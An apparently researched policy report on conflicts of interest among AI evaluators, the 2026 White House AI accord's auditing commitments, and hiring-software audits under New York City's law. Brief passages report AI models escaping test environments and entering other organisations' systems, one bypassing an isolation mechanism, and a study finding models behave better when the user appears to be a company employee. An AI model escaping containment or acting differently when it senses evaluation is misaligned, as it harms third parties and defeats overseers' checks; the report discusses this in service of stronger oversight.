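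Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so it could survive losing this contract, though the people at Faculty who do the work may be more worried about losing it. Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. It makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous blog post, describes it as already a customer for Anthropic's programming tool and a partner in deploying its models. If that is right, Accenture has the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's letter rules out. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI as a qualification for the work, and it probably is one. But a firm that helps clients install Claude would lose business if it reported that Claude was unsafe.

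SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, also tests models for OpenAI and Meta, as the AI Safety Index recorded in July. It could therefore lose Anthropic's goodwill and still have access to some frontier models. The Forum lists SecureBio as an early adopter of AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators, which requires a published policy on conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays SecureBio, or who else funds its work for the company.

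### What METR has disclosed since 2024

In 2024 Stephen Casper and others wrote that METR's relationships with developers were not publicly detailed. METR's website now lists companies with which it has run trial risk assessments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says these companies gave it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for the use of their models. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering.

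METR says it has not accepted money from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

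Transluce, a non-profit that also belongs to the Forum, accepts the donations from developers' employees that METR bans, and publishes what share of its income they provide. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all donated without conditions. METR, however, describes its free tokens as "significant" without giving their value. They could be worth a lot. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a theft that gives some idea of the sums, though it is unclear whether any of the stolen credits were donated.

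METR has a written policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not mitigate. Under the policy, as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR should write down staff members' potential conflicts in full, imagine publishing them, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in its work. The test is demanding, but METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think.

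METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. But METR decides how much to disclose. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Some details of both may therefore remain private.

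The table compares what is known about the three evaluators.

| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from Anthropic | None | Unclear | Anthropic pays |
| Free use of models | "Significant" free tokens from several developers, value not stated | Unclear | Unclear |
| Other funding | Donors, many of them named, and a small European Union contract | Unclear | Fees from many other clients |
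| Staff ties | Strong social ties, shared offices, a job offer that one evaluator declined | Unclear | Unclear |
| Other work with developers | Risk assessments for Anthropic and its rivals | Tests for OpenAI and Meta | Helps clients adopt AI; Anthropic customer and partner, according to claudenews |

Of the three evaluators, only METR is known to have described its staff's ties to the companies it tests, which may be why it looks the most compromised by them. Accenture's staff may have just as many friends at Anthropic.

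### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges (2026) makes the fullest argument against relying on METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay published on 16 September, about a month before the METR team's new access became public. Amodei had named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges thinks METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for such a role, and calls Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie".

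Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges believes METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

Gyges notes that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the developers' main product. Gyges suggests that an organisation receiving something worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, but does not suggest that METR would resell the tokens.

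Gyges also traces connections through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of non-profit work on AI. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut the financial tie but recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

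The other objections would apply even to an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom test models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a conventional auditor enforceable powers.

Well before Amodei made the comparison, METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. This is a good answer to the charge that METR exaggerates its own importance, but a weaker one to Gyges's complaint that METR failed to correct Amodei.

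METR's Ajeya Cotra published an essay nine days after Gyges's that contains a better reply, though it does not address Gyges. Cotra agreed that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, and wanted other researchers to have access to evidence about risk. An evaluator's friendships matter less if strangers can check its reasoning. Anthropic's redactions in November weakened this reply.

METR's later work is further evidence that it can say things Anthropic would dislike. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it rejected one of the company's arguments and showed that a public statement had left out an important qualification. It did this with a small team, so Gyges's point about numbers does not settle the matter for a narrow question. But six people could not monitor everything a company of thousands does, and published criticism cannot show what an evaluator chose to leave out.

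Gyges's proposal for a conventional auditor has its own problem, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer or know people who do. A developer that rules out everyone with personal ties may therefore end up with evaluators who are easier to fool or who work for a fee. Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture is much bigger than METR and probably has fewer staff who socialise with Anthropic's, but Anthropic pays it.

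Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, since it has no legal power to stay at Anthropic or to make the company change anything. This objection is the strongest part of the essay. Gyges does not quite argue that METR's ties make its reports worthless, and that argument would be less convincing. A friendly critic with good access can still find mistakes, as METR did, though its silence about a problem is weaker evidence than its criticism.

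### Payment, access, funders and personal links

The two disputes involve four kinds of tie, and disclosure does more about some of them than others.

Payment is the easiest tie to disclose. An evaluator can state who paid, how much, and whether any of the money depended on the result, and readers need no special knowledge to understand this. Transluce promises to disclose when a developer has paid for an evaluation and to require the developer to do the same. But a disclosed fee still gives the evaluator a reason to please the client, and the coin-jar experiment suggests that readers may not allow for this enough. Removing the tie requires another source of funding, such as the pooled or government fund that Anthropic says it would prefer.

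Free tokens are harder to classify. An evaluator needs tokens to run the model it is testing, so those are part of its access. Tokens for its other research and engineering are closer to a gift. METR uses its free tokens for both, and could make the size of the gift much clearer by publishing separate totals for testing and other work, ideally for each developer.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access, as METR has acknowledged. Disclosure can cover the formal terms: who can end the arrangement, how much notice they must give, and whether the evaluator may tell the public that it ended. It cannot reveal the questions an evaluator decided not to ask, and the evaluator may not know how much its wish to be invited back softened its wording. The protected funding that the AI Evaluator Forum demands would help an evaluator survive losing a client, but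 it would not restore the evaluator's access. A right of access that the developer could not withdraw would do more, but it would probably require a law or a binding contract.

Shared funders are harder for readers to assess, even when evaluators name their donors, because a list of foundations does not show who supplied their money or what shares those people own. Bak-Coleman has tried to trace these links by mapping the connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, their charities and the Forum's twelve members. In this map, investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector with the same links to BP and Shell, and thinks this network of ties is enough to damage public trust, even if a particular donor has given shares away or a particular employee has sold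 them.

The comparison with oil companies is useful but limited, because people in the network may want different results. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic gains if evaluators reassure its customers. But many of the same donors give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may find an alarming report more persuasive. METR's November estimate could suit both interests, since a company that improves its models twice as fast looks more dangerous to some readers and more valuable to others. Readers who know about a shared funder therefore have reason to be careful, but often can't tell which way the funding might bias the results. More varied funding would help, as would a second evaluator from outside the network.

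A developer can also have a financial tie to the evaluator of a rival. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, the AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from doing the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

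Personal links are the hardest to disclose well. Under AEF-1, evaluators state whether anyone on the team is "simultaneously" working for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that someone could truthfully answer no after leaving the developer last month, or while considering a job there. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. By that standard, METR would have had more to declare. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. In the November assessment, METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, but went beyond the checklist's requirements by disclosing that one evaluator had discussed a job offer with Anthropic.

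An evaluator could close that gap by adding a four-year window and a question about job offers. Past employment is easy to check once a report names its authors, and Bak-Coleman found some of these examples on people's own websites. Friendships and relationships are harder to disclose, because few people would want to list former partners in a technical report, and requiring it might drive good evaluators away. METR's general statement about social ties protects evaluators' privacy, but readers cannot tell whether it applies to the people who wrote a given report.

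METR's conflict policy already has staff write down the details of their ties to developers. For each assessment, METR could publish the number of team members who had worked for the developer in the past four years, had discussed a job there, or had a partner or close friend on its staff, without naming anyone. If five of six evaluators had such a tie, readers would have good reason to want a second opinion. Publishing the number would not make those five more impartial. To remove their influence, METR would have to take them off the assessment, and it might struggle to find five others who could do the work.

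## The White House accord of 2026 and its external auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have an outsider check its safety controls. Anthropic had already begun choosing outside evaluators. The agreement is voluntary, and other large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

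The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term on the day of the accord. The signatories promised that their models would not hack into other systems. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The OpenAI model behind a breach at Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). An outside auditor might have noticed that this mechanism was weak.

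### The four commitments and the board committee

Under the first commitment, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. Under the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Under the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. Under the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that problems are fixed.

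The auditors' reports go to that board committee, which also hears from the internal teams. The signatories did not list the government, customers or the public as recipients. Brundage and colleagues would add a summary for the public and, in some cases, a copy for a regulator.

The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Suppose a company intends its monitoring software to check one in twenty of the sessions in which AI agents work on its code. An auditor who finds that it does so can report that the control works, without considering whether one in twenty is enough. The first commitment does call for "robust" controls, and a thorough auditor may also assess their strength, but a company could hire one who does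 not.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published them on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the last day of | What each company should have |
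|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | An outside auditor, already hired |
| December 2026 | A published roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| January 2027 | If possible, a first check on compliance by an independent committee of its board |

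The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most limited kind of audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so a committee that meets in January may have little or nothing from an auditor hired in late December. The committee would then be reviewing compliance based mostly on what the company's own staff told it.

The order of the dates also means that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to test against. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works or to point out gaps in the draft standards. But if the auditor writes the standards, it will later be checking its own work.

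The roadmap is the only thing the companies have to announce. It may be informative, since a reader could compare the planned controls with those at other companies, but it will describe what a company intends to do rather than what an auditor found.

### Five questions about the text

The table compares the accord with what a reader would need in order to judge one of its audits.

| Question | What the signatories agreed | What they left out |
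|---|---|---|
| Must the company name the auditor? | To work with an external auditor or evaluator | Any duty to name it |
| Must anyone declare conflicts of interest? | That the auditor will be "independent" | A definition of independence, and any duty to declare ties |
| Must the auditor report its method and reasoning? | That the board committee will receive reports | What those reports must contain |
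| Must anyone publish anything? | Nothing | Any public report, summary or notice that an audit took place |
| What happens if the controls fail? | That the company will fix the problems promptly | A deadline, a penalty, and any duty to tell outsiders or delay a release |

A company can therefore keep its promise by 31 December without telling the public whom it hired. This would change little for a company such as Google DeepMind, which has often not named its outside testers.

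Eleven days before the accord, the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions, which cover commercial ties and rewards and which the signatories could have used as a model for handling conflicts of interest. The accord addresses such conflicts only with the word "independent". A firm that sells consulting services to the company it audits could call itself independent, as could one that refuses the company's money.

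The accord also allows its auditors to send the board a one-line opinion. Board members will presumably want more and can ask for it, but they may not know which details matter. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August study by Transluce that gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model from an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. The board could not allow for this unless the auditor's report described the test set-up.

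Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none. The accord does not cover auditors' access to staff or models. If an audit report also left this out, it would be hard for readers to tell whether the auditor had investigated the company or seen only what the company chose to show.

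The lack of any duty to publish matters most when an audit goes badly. Suppose an auditor had tested OpenAI's isolation mechanism before the Hugging Face breach and found a way around it. Under the accord, the auditor would have told the board committee and the company would have had to repair the mechanism, which would have been a good result. But if the auditor had found that a model had already used the gap to enter another company's system, the accord would still have required a report only to that committee. OpenAI might have told the other company, voluntarily or because a law required it, but the accord did not oblige anyone to do so.

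Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company will face no penalty for missing the new deadlines. A missed deadline might embarrass a company, but only if outsiders find out about it. They will be able to see on 1 January whether the roadmap is missing, but they cannot tell whether a company has hired an auditor unless it announces this.

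### Auditors named so far

Anthropic has done the most in public. It has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and METR has already published an assessment based on its work inside the company. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in an essay published on 12 September, seventeen days before the accord. As Krywko describes it, the evaluators would have a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

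Chiodo thought that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected political and commercial considerations to decide what was redacted. Anthropic's heavy redactions in November give both views some support. Even so, Amodei's proposal gave the public a right to hear from the evaluators, subject to redactions, but the accord he signed does not.

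OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November. Neither the accord nor the December schedule identifies an auditor for the other four companies. Any of them may have hired one already, since a company can meet the commitment without announcing the hire.

The AI Safety Index lists outside testers for Google and Meta, but they tested models before release, which is different from checking whether a company's internal controls work. Someone who has spent two weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of a chatbot may never have seen the software that monitors the company's own agents. The index found no outside testers for xAI's Grok 4.1, so SpaceX may have more work to do than the others. The index did not cover Nvidia.

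### Criticism from firms that sell audits

Some of the most specific criticism of the accord has come from people who want to conduct the audits. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, as a note at the top of Desai's Fortune column discloses. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and businesses that buy their products would not know how much to trust either.

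Desai's main example is an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design the controls, readers have reason to doubt its objectivity. If the scope leaves out a major risk, customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to declare commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to an independent quality review. Accreditation could be a further check where appropriate.

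Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, made a related argument in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He thinks that the accord needs rules for auditors, and that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms would probably gain from such rules. Accreditation costs money and takes time. Schellman already has it, but a small non-profit that knows far more about testing frontier models may not, so requiring accreditation could send much of the work to firms like these. Desai partly anticipates this objection, writing that technical evaluators understand how models behave, assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai also warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

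Sullivan and Desai could be right despite their interest in the outcome. Sullivan's point about undercutting fits the evidence from Gujarat, where cheap audits produced false readings. Desai's claim that the accord leaves its key terms undefined is easy to check.

Desai wants reports that boards, regulators and customers can understand, but does not call for anyone to publish them in full. A business deciding whether to buy an AI system could learn who had assessed it and what the assessor had left out, while a person affected by the system might learn neither. Accreditation would also only partly solve the independence problem, because the developer would still choose and pay its auditor.

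Existing standards might give the companies a starting point. Deutscher mentions AIUC-1, a framework for AI audits that the start-up AIUC developed with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms. Desai describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination by accountants of a company's controls over matters such as security. The service retests AI agents every quarter. It seems better suited to a business that wants to show customers that an agent is secure than to a developer training a new frontier model, but regular retesting would be useful for both.

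### The case made for the accord

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump defended the accord by arguing that the companies would police each other and have enough reason to behave, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the accord a statement of principles that sets expectations, and said its signatories would provide "oversight and transparency".

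Trump's argument has some merit. A company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and much of its value, so its board has a strong reason to want honest reports from its auditors. The incentive is weaker for harm that nobody can trace to the company, or that falls mostly on other people. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, makes a similar objection in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Pascal thinks that competition is driving developers to make unsafe decisions while the American people bear the consequences, and that only liability, regulation and changing that competition would reduce the risks.

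It is harder to see how the companies would police each other. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and one company might notice at these meetings that another's controls were poor. But they did not agree to share their auditors' reports, so Google would have no more right than the public to know what an auditor had found at Meta.

The accord's text does not provide the transparency Johnson promised, at least to the public. It may make a company more transparent to its own board, which has some value if directors previously heard about safety only from managers.

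The companies' defence is mostly about trust. The signatories wrote in the accord that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles themselves and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. An audit the public never hears about can't do much for that confidence, so the companies may want to publish more than they promised, though they would have an obvious reason to start with the favourable results.

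A short, general text did have advantages. Six competitors signed it, and some of them might have refused a version with detailed rules on publication and conflicts. Krywko also reports that there is no settled standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, so detailed rules written in September could have been poor. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord is meant to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The companies could still answer all five questions at their regular meetings, but they would then be writing the rules for auditors they hire themselves.

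It is uncertain how much the accord changes in practice. Deutscher and NPR both note that the companies already followed several of the practices or had promised to. The most important additions are probably the dates and the outside check on internal controls. The signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and some state laws and bills in Congress already go further. A law that copied the accord word for word would make the audits compulsory, but the public would still not get a report.

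### The government's own tests before release

The US government has a separate way to learn about new models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", under which federal agencies were to work "collaboratively with the private sector", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and worried that it could make the United States lose its lead over China. In June, Fortune (2026) described the order as a voluntary collaboration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

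According to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the order provides for classified benchmarks for AI models. The administration then drew up a framework for testing models before release and kept it private. In August, Fortune (2026) reported some of its likely contents. Companies would submit a model for a 30-day review. During the review, the government would have the model held in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's own employees would have limited access.

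That last rule could matter a good deal. METR's May report covered the risks from models that companies use internally, and a limit on staff access would reduce those risks for a month. It would also burden a company whose engineers rely on its newest model. Without the text of the framework, outsiders can't tell how strict the limit is, or whether the final version includes it.

Smaller developers have a more immediate problem with the secrecy. Some that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, told Fortune that they did not know whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would involve. A few worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. These smaller developers cannot easily challenge rules they have not seen, while the large companies that take part at least know how the government treats them.

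The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Publishing the benchmarks or many of the individual results could help attackers or let a developer train a model to pass. These usual reasons for secrecy are much weaker for the rules of the process, such as which companies may take part, how long a review lasts, which broad types of risk it covers and what officials do if a model does badly.

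Because of this secrecy, when a company launches a new model, the public may also not know whether the government tested it, whether it passed, or whether anyone asked the company to change it before release. A company could mention a review in its advertising, and readers would have no published criteria for judging the review.

The accord does not fill this gap. The government's testers examine the model, while the accord's auditors examine the company's controls, and both would learn more by sharing their findings. If testers found that a model was good at breaking into networks, for example, an auditor would know to closely examine the controls that keep it inside a test environment. The signatories made no provision for the auditors to share their reports with the government, or for the government to share its test results with the auditors.

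## Hiring software: HireVue's voluntary audit and New York City's audit law

The companies that signed the White House accord can decide what to tell the public about their audits. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, had the same freedom in January 2021, when it released an audit that no law required. In July 2023, New York City began requiring employers to publish yearly audits of such software.

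### HireVue's audit

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who had written a well-known book about harmful algorithms. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 and summarised it in an eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). The audit examined one use of HireVue's software, the ready-made assessments that employers gave to students and others early in their careers. Applicants answered interview questions on video and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities such as communication and adaptability. The highest scorers went on to an interview, the lowest scorers were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

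ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked people, including HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. The audit found at least one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech to analyse. This happened more often to some ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants gave more very short answers. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap. ORCAA gave no figures on how applicants with short answers then fared.

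The auditors did not examine the software's code or training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said that the company had not limited their access and that ORCAA preferred to focus on the people affected. ORCAA described how HireVue compares pass rates between groups and worked through an example, but published none of HireVue's actual rates. It also accepted HireVue's word on which problems the company had fixed. ORCAA admitted this and the audit's narrow scope in its report, so the report would do well under the audit card's limitations heading. The report would do badly under integrity because it did not mention ORCAA's fee or any rights HireVue had over the text.

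### The announcement and the report

VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* describes how people had to sign a legal agreement before they could read HireVue's audit report. Alex Engler, who studied AI governance at the Brookings Institution, had to promise not to share the document in any way. In a Fast Company article reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021), he accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit, but because of this promise he could not quote the passages that supported the charge.

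The charge is fair on at least one point. HireVue's press release (2021) called the assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", and that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one. The audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as an applicant's future sales.

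ORCAA's main finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ready-made assessments it had examined. HireVue also replaced "the" with its own name, in square brackets, so the sentence could be read as covering all its products. In *Industry leadership*, a blog post published the same day, Zuloaga (2021) quoted the finding at greater length but again described the assessment as representative.

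HireVue replied, correctly, that the report was publicly available and that the press release had named the specific use. Zuloaga added that the chosen case overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants take. But readers had to sign an agreement to see that ORCAA had described the case differently. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, so ORCAA did not publicly correct HireVue's account. HireVue had also announced that the two firms would keep working together, which gave ORCAA a commercial reason to avoid a dispute.

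Engler's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, published by Brookings, contrasts this audit with one of pymetrics, another hiring software company. Researchers from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' data and source code as well as its documents, and looked at seven models, some chosen at random. They received their funding before delivering any results and kept the right to publish, but they did not disclose bias figures for the finished models. Several pymetrics employees co-authored the paper on the audit, and other researchers criticised the company for marketing the work as a third-party audit.

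### What auditors said about disclosure

HireVue released some information about its audit, but most auditors who were asked for a link to their audit process in one survey didn't provide one. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports a survey of 152 people who worked on algorithmic audits or close to them, 56 of whom had taken part in one. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link, seven linked to some documentation and four to results, and several of the others cited confidentiality agreements with clients.

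About 82% of respondents thought the law should require some disclosure of results, though they split almost evenly between releasing everything, including code and methods, and releasing only key figures. O'Neil said in an interview for the study that auditors cannot insist on disclosure themselves because clients "simply won't hire me". She had also told The Markup that ORCAA most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared finding a problem they could not fix. A legal duty to publish means auditors need not insist on disclosure, but it gives those lawyers more reason to fear an audit.

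The sample was mostly American and European, and people who answer a survey about auditing may favour disclosure more than those who ignore it. The survey is better evidence of the gap between what auditors say they want and what they do than of how widely they support disclosure. The people respondents named as the best auditors had published their work, so publishing does not seem to have harmed their standing with colleagues.

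### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

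The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or other simple output, but only if this output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Because the test depends on how the employer uses the output, two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit.

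According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an independent auditor under the law is an outside expert with no financial stake in the product's success or the employer's results. The employer still chooses and hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The market is also small. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites a study in which three firms produced more than half of the published reports.

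The audit must compare the software's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. The public summary gives the source of the data and each group's selection or scoring rate and impact ratio.

### The impact ratio

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer's software passes 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67.

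American employment regulators use a ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation, but a higher one does not prove that the employer is fair. New York City sets no minimum, so under Local Law 144 an employer with a ratio of 0.67 can keep using the software as long as it posts the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

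The ratio alone shows little about how many people the difference affects. Selection rates of 90% and 60% also give 0.67, as do rates of 3% and 2%. The ratio is the same when three of ten men and two of ten women pass, although one more woman passing would make the rates equal. The published rates and numbers of applicants help readers judge how many people are affected, but only if they know how to use them.

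When software only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only those at the very top. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men and two are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch between the audit's measure and how employers use the scores among the main weaknesses of the city's audits.

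They also found that missing data could change many results. For example, if 300 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.87, which is above 0.8. But another 400 applicants might not have stated their sex, with 40 of them passing. If all 400 were women, the pass rate for women would be 300 in 1,400, or 21%, and the ratio would be 0.71. That assumption is extreme, but a reader who sees only the 0.87 cannot tell how much the missing data could change it.

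Employers may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the reports that Wright and colleagues (below) collected, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Employers that use the same software can pool their data, provided each contributes some of its own. Pooling makes the figures steadier but may hide an employer whose results are much worse than average.

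The calculation does not measure how well the software finds suitable employees. A program that scored people at random would have impact ratios close to 1. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor, or some future standard, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not settle whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An employer can therefore publish everything the law requires without explaining any of these choices. Europe's rules for audits of large online platforms require much fuller reports.

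HackerRank, which sells tests for programmers, had BABL AI audit its plagiarism detector. According to a posted summary, BABL AI gave an opinion on HackerRank's own assertions about its bias testing, and HackerRank remained responsible for keeping its documents free of misrepresentation. BABL AI expressly said it had not decided whether the law covered the detector.

The table compares ORCAA's report with the least that an employer can publish under Local Law 144.

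| | ORCAA's report on HireVue | Minimum under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | None | Required for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations |
| Concerns raised by people affected | Described | Not required |
| Fixes planned or made | Listed, on HireVue's word | Not required |
| Limitations | Stated | Not required |
| Auditor's fee and contract terms | Not stated | Not required |
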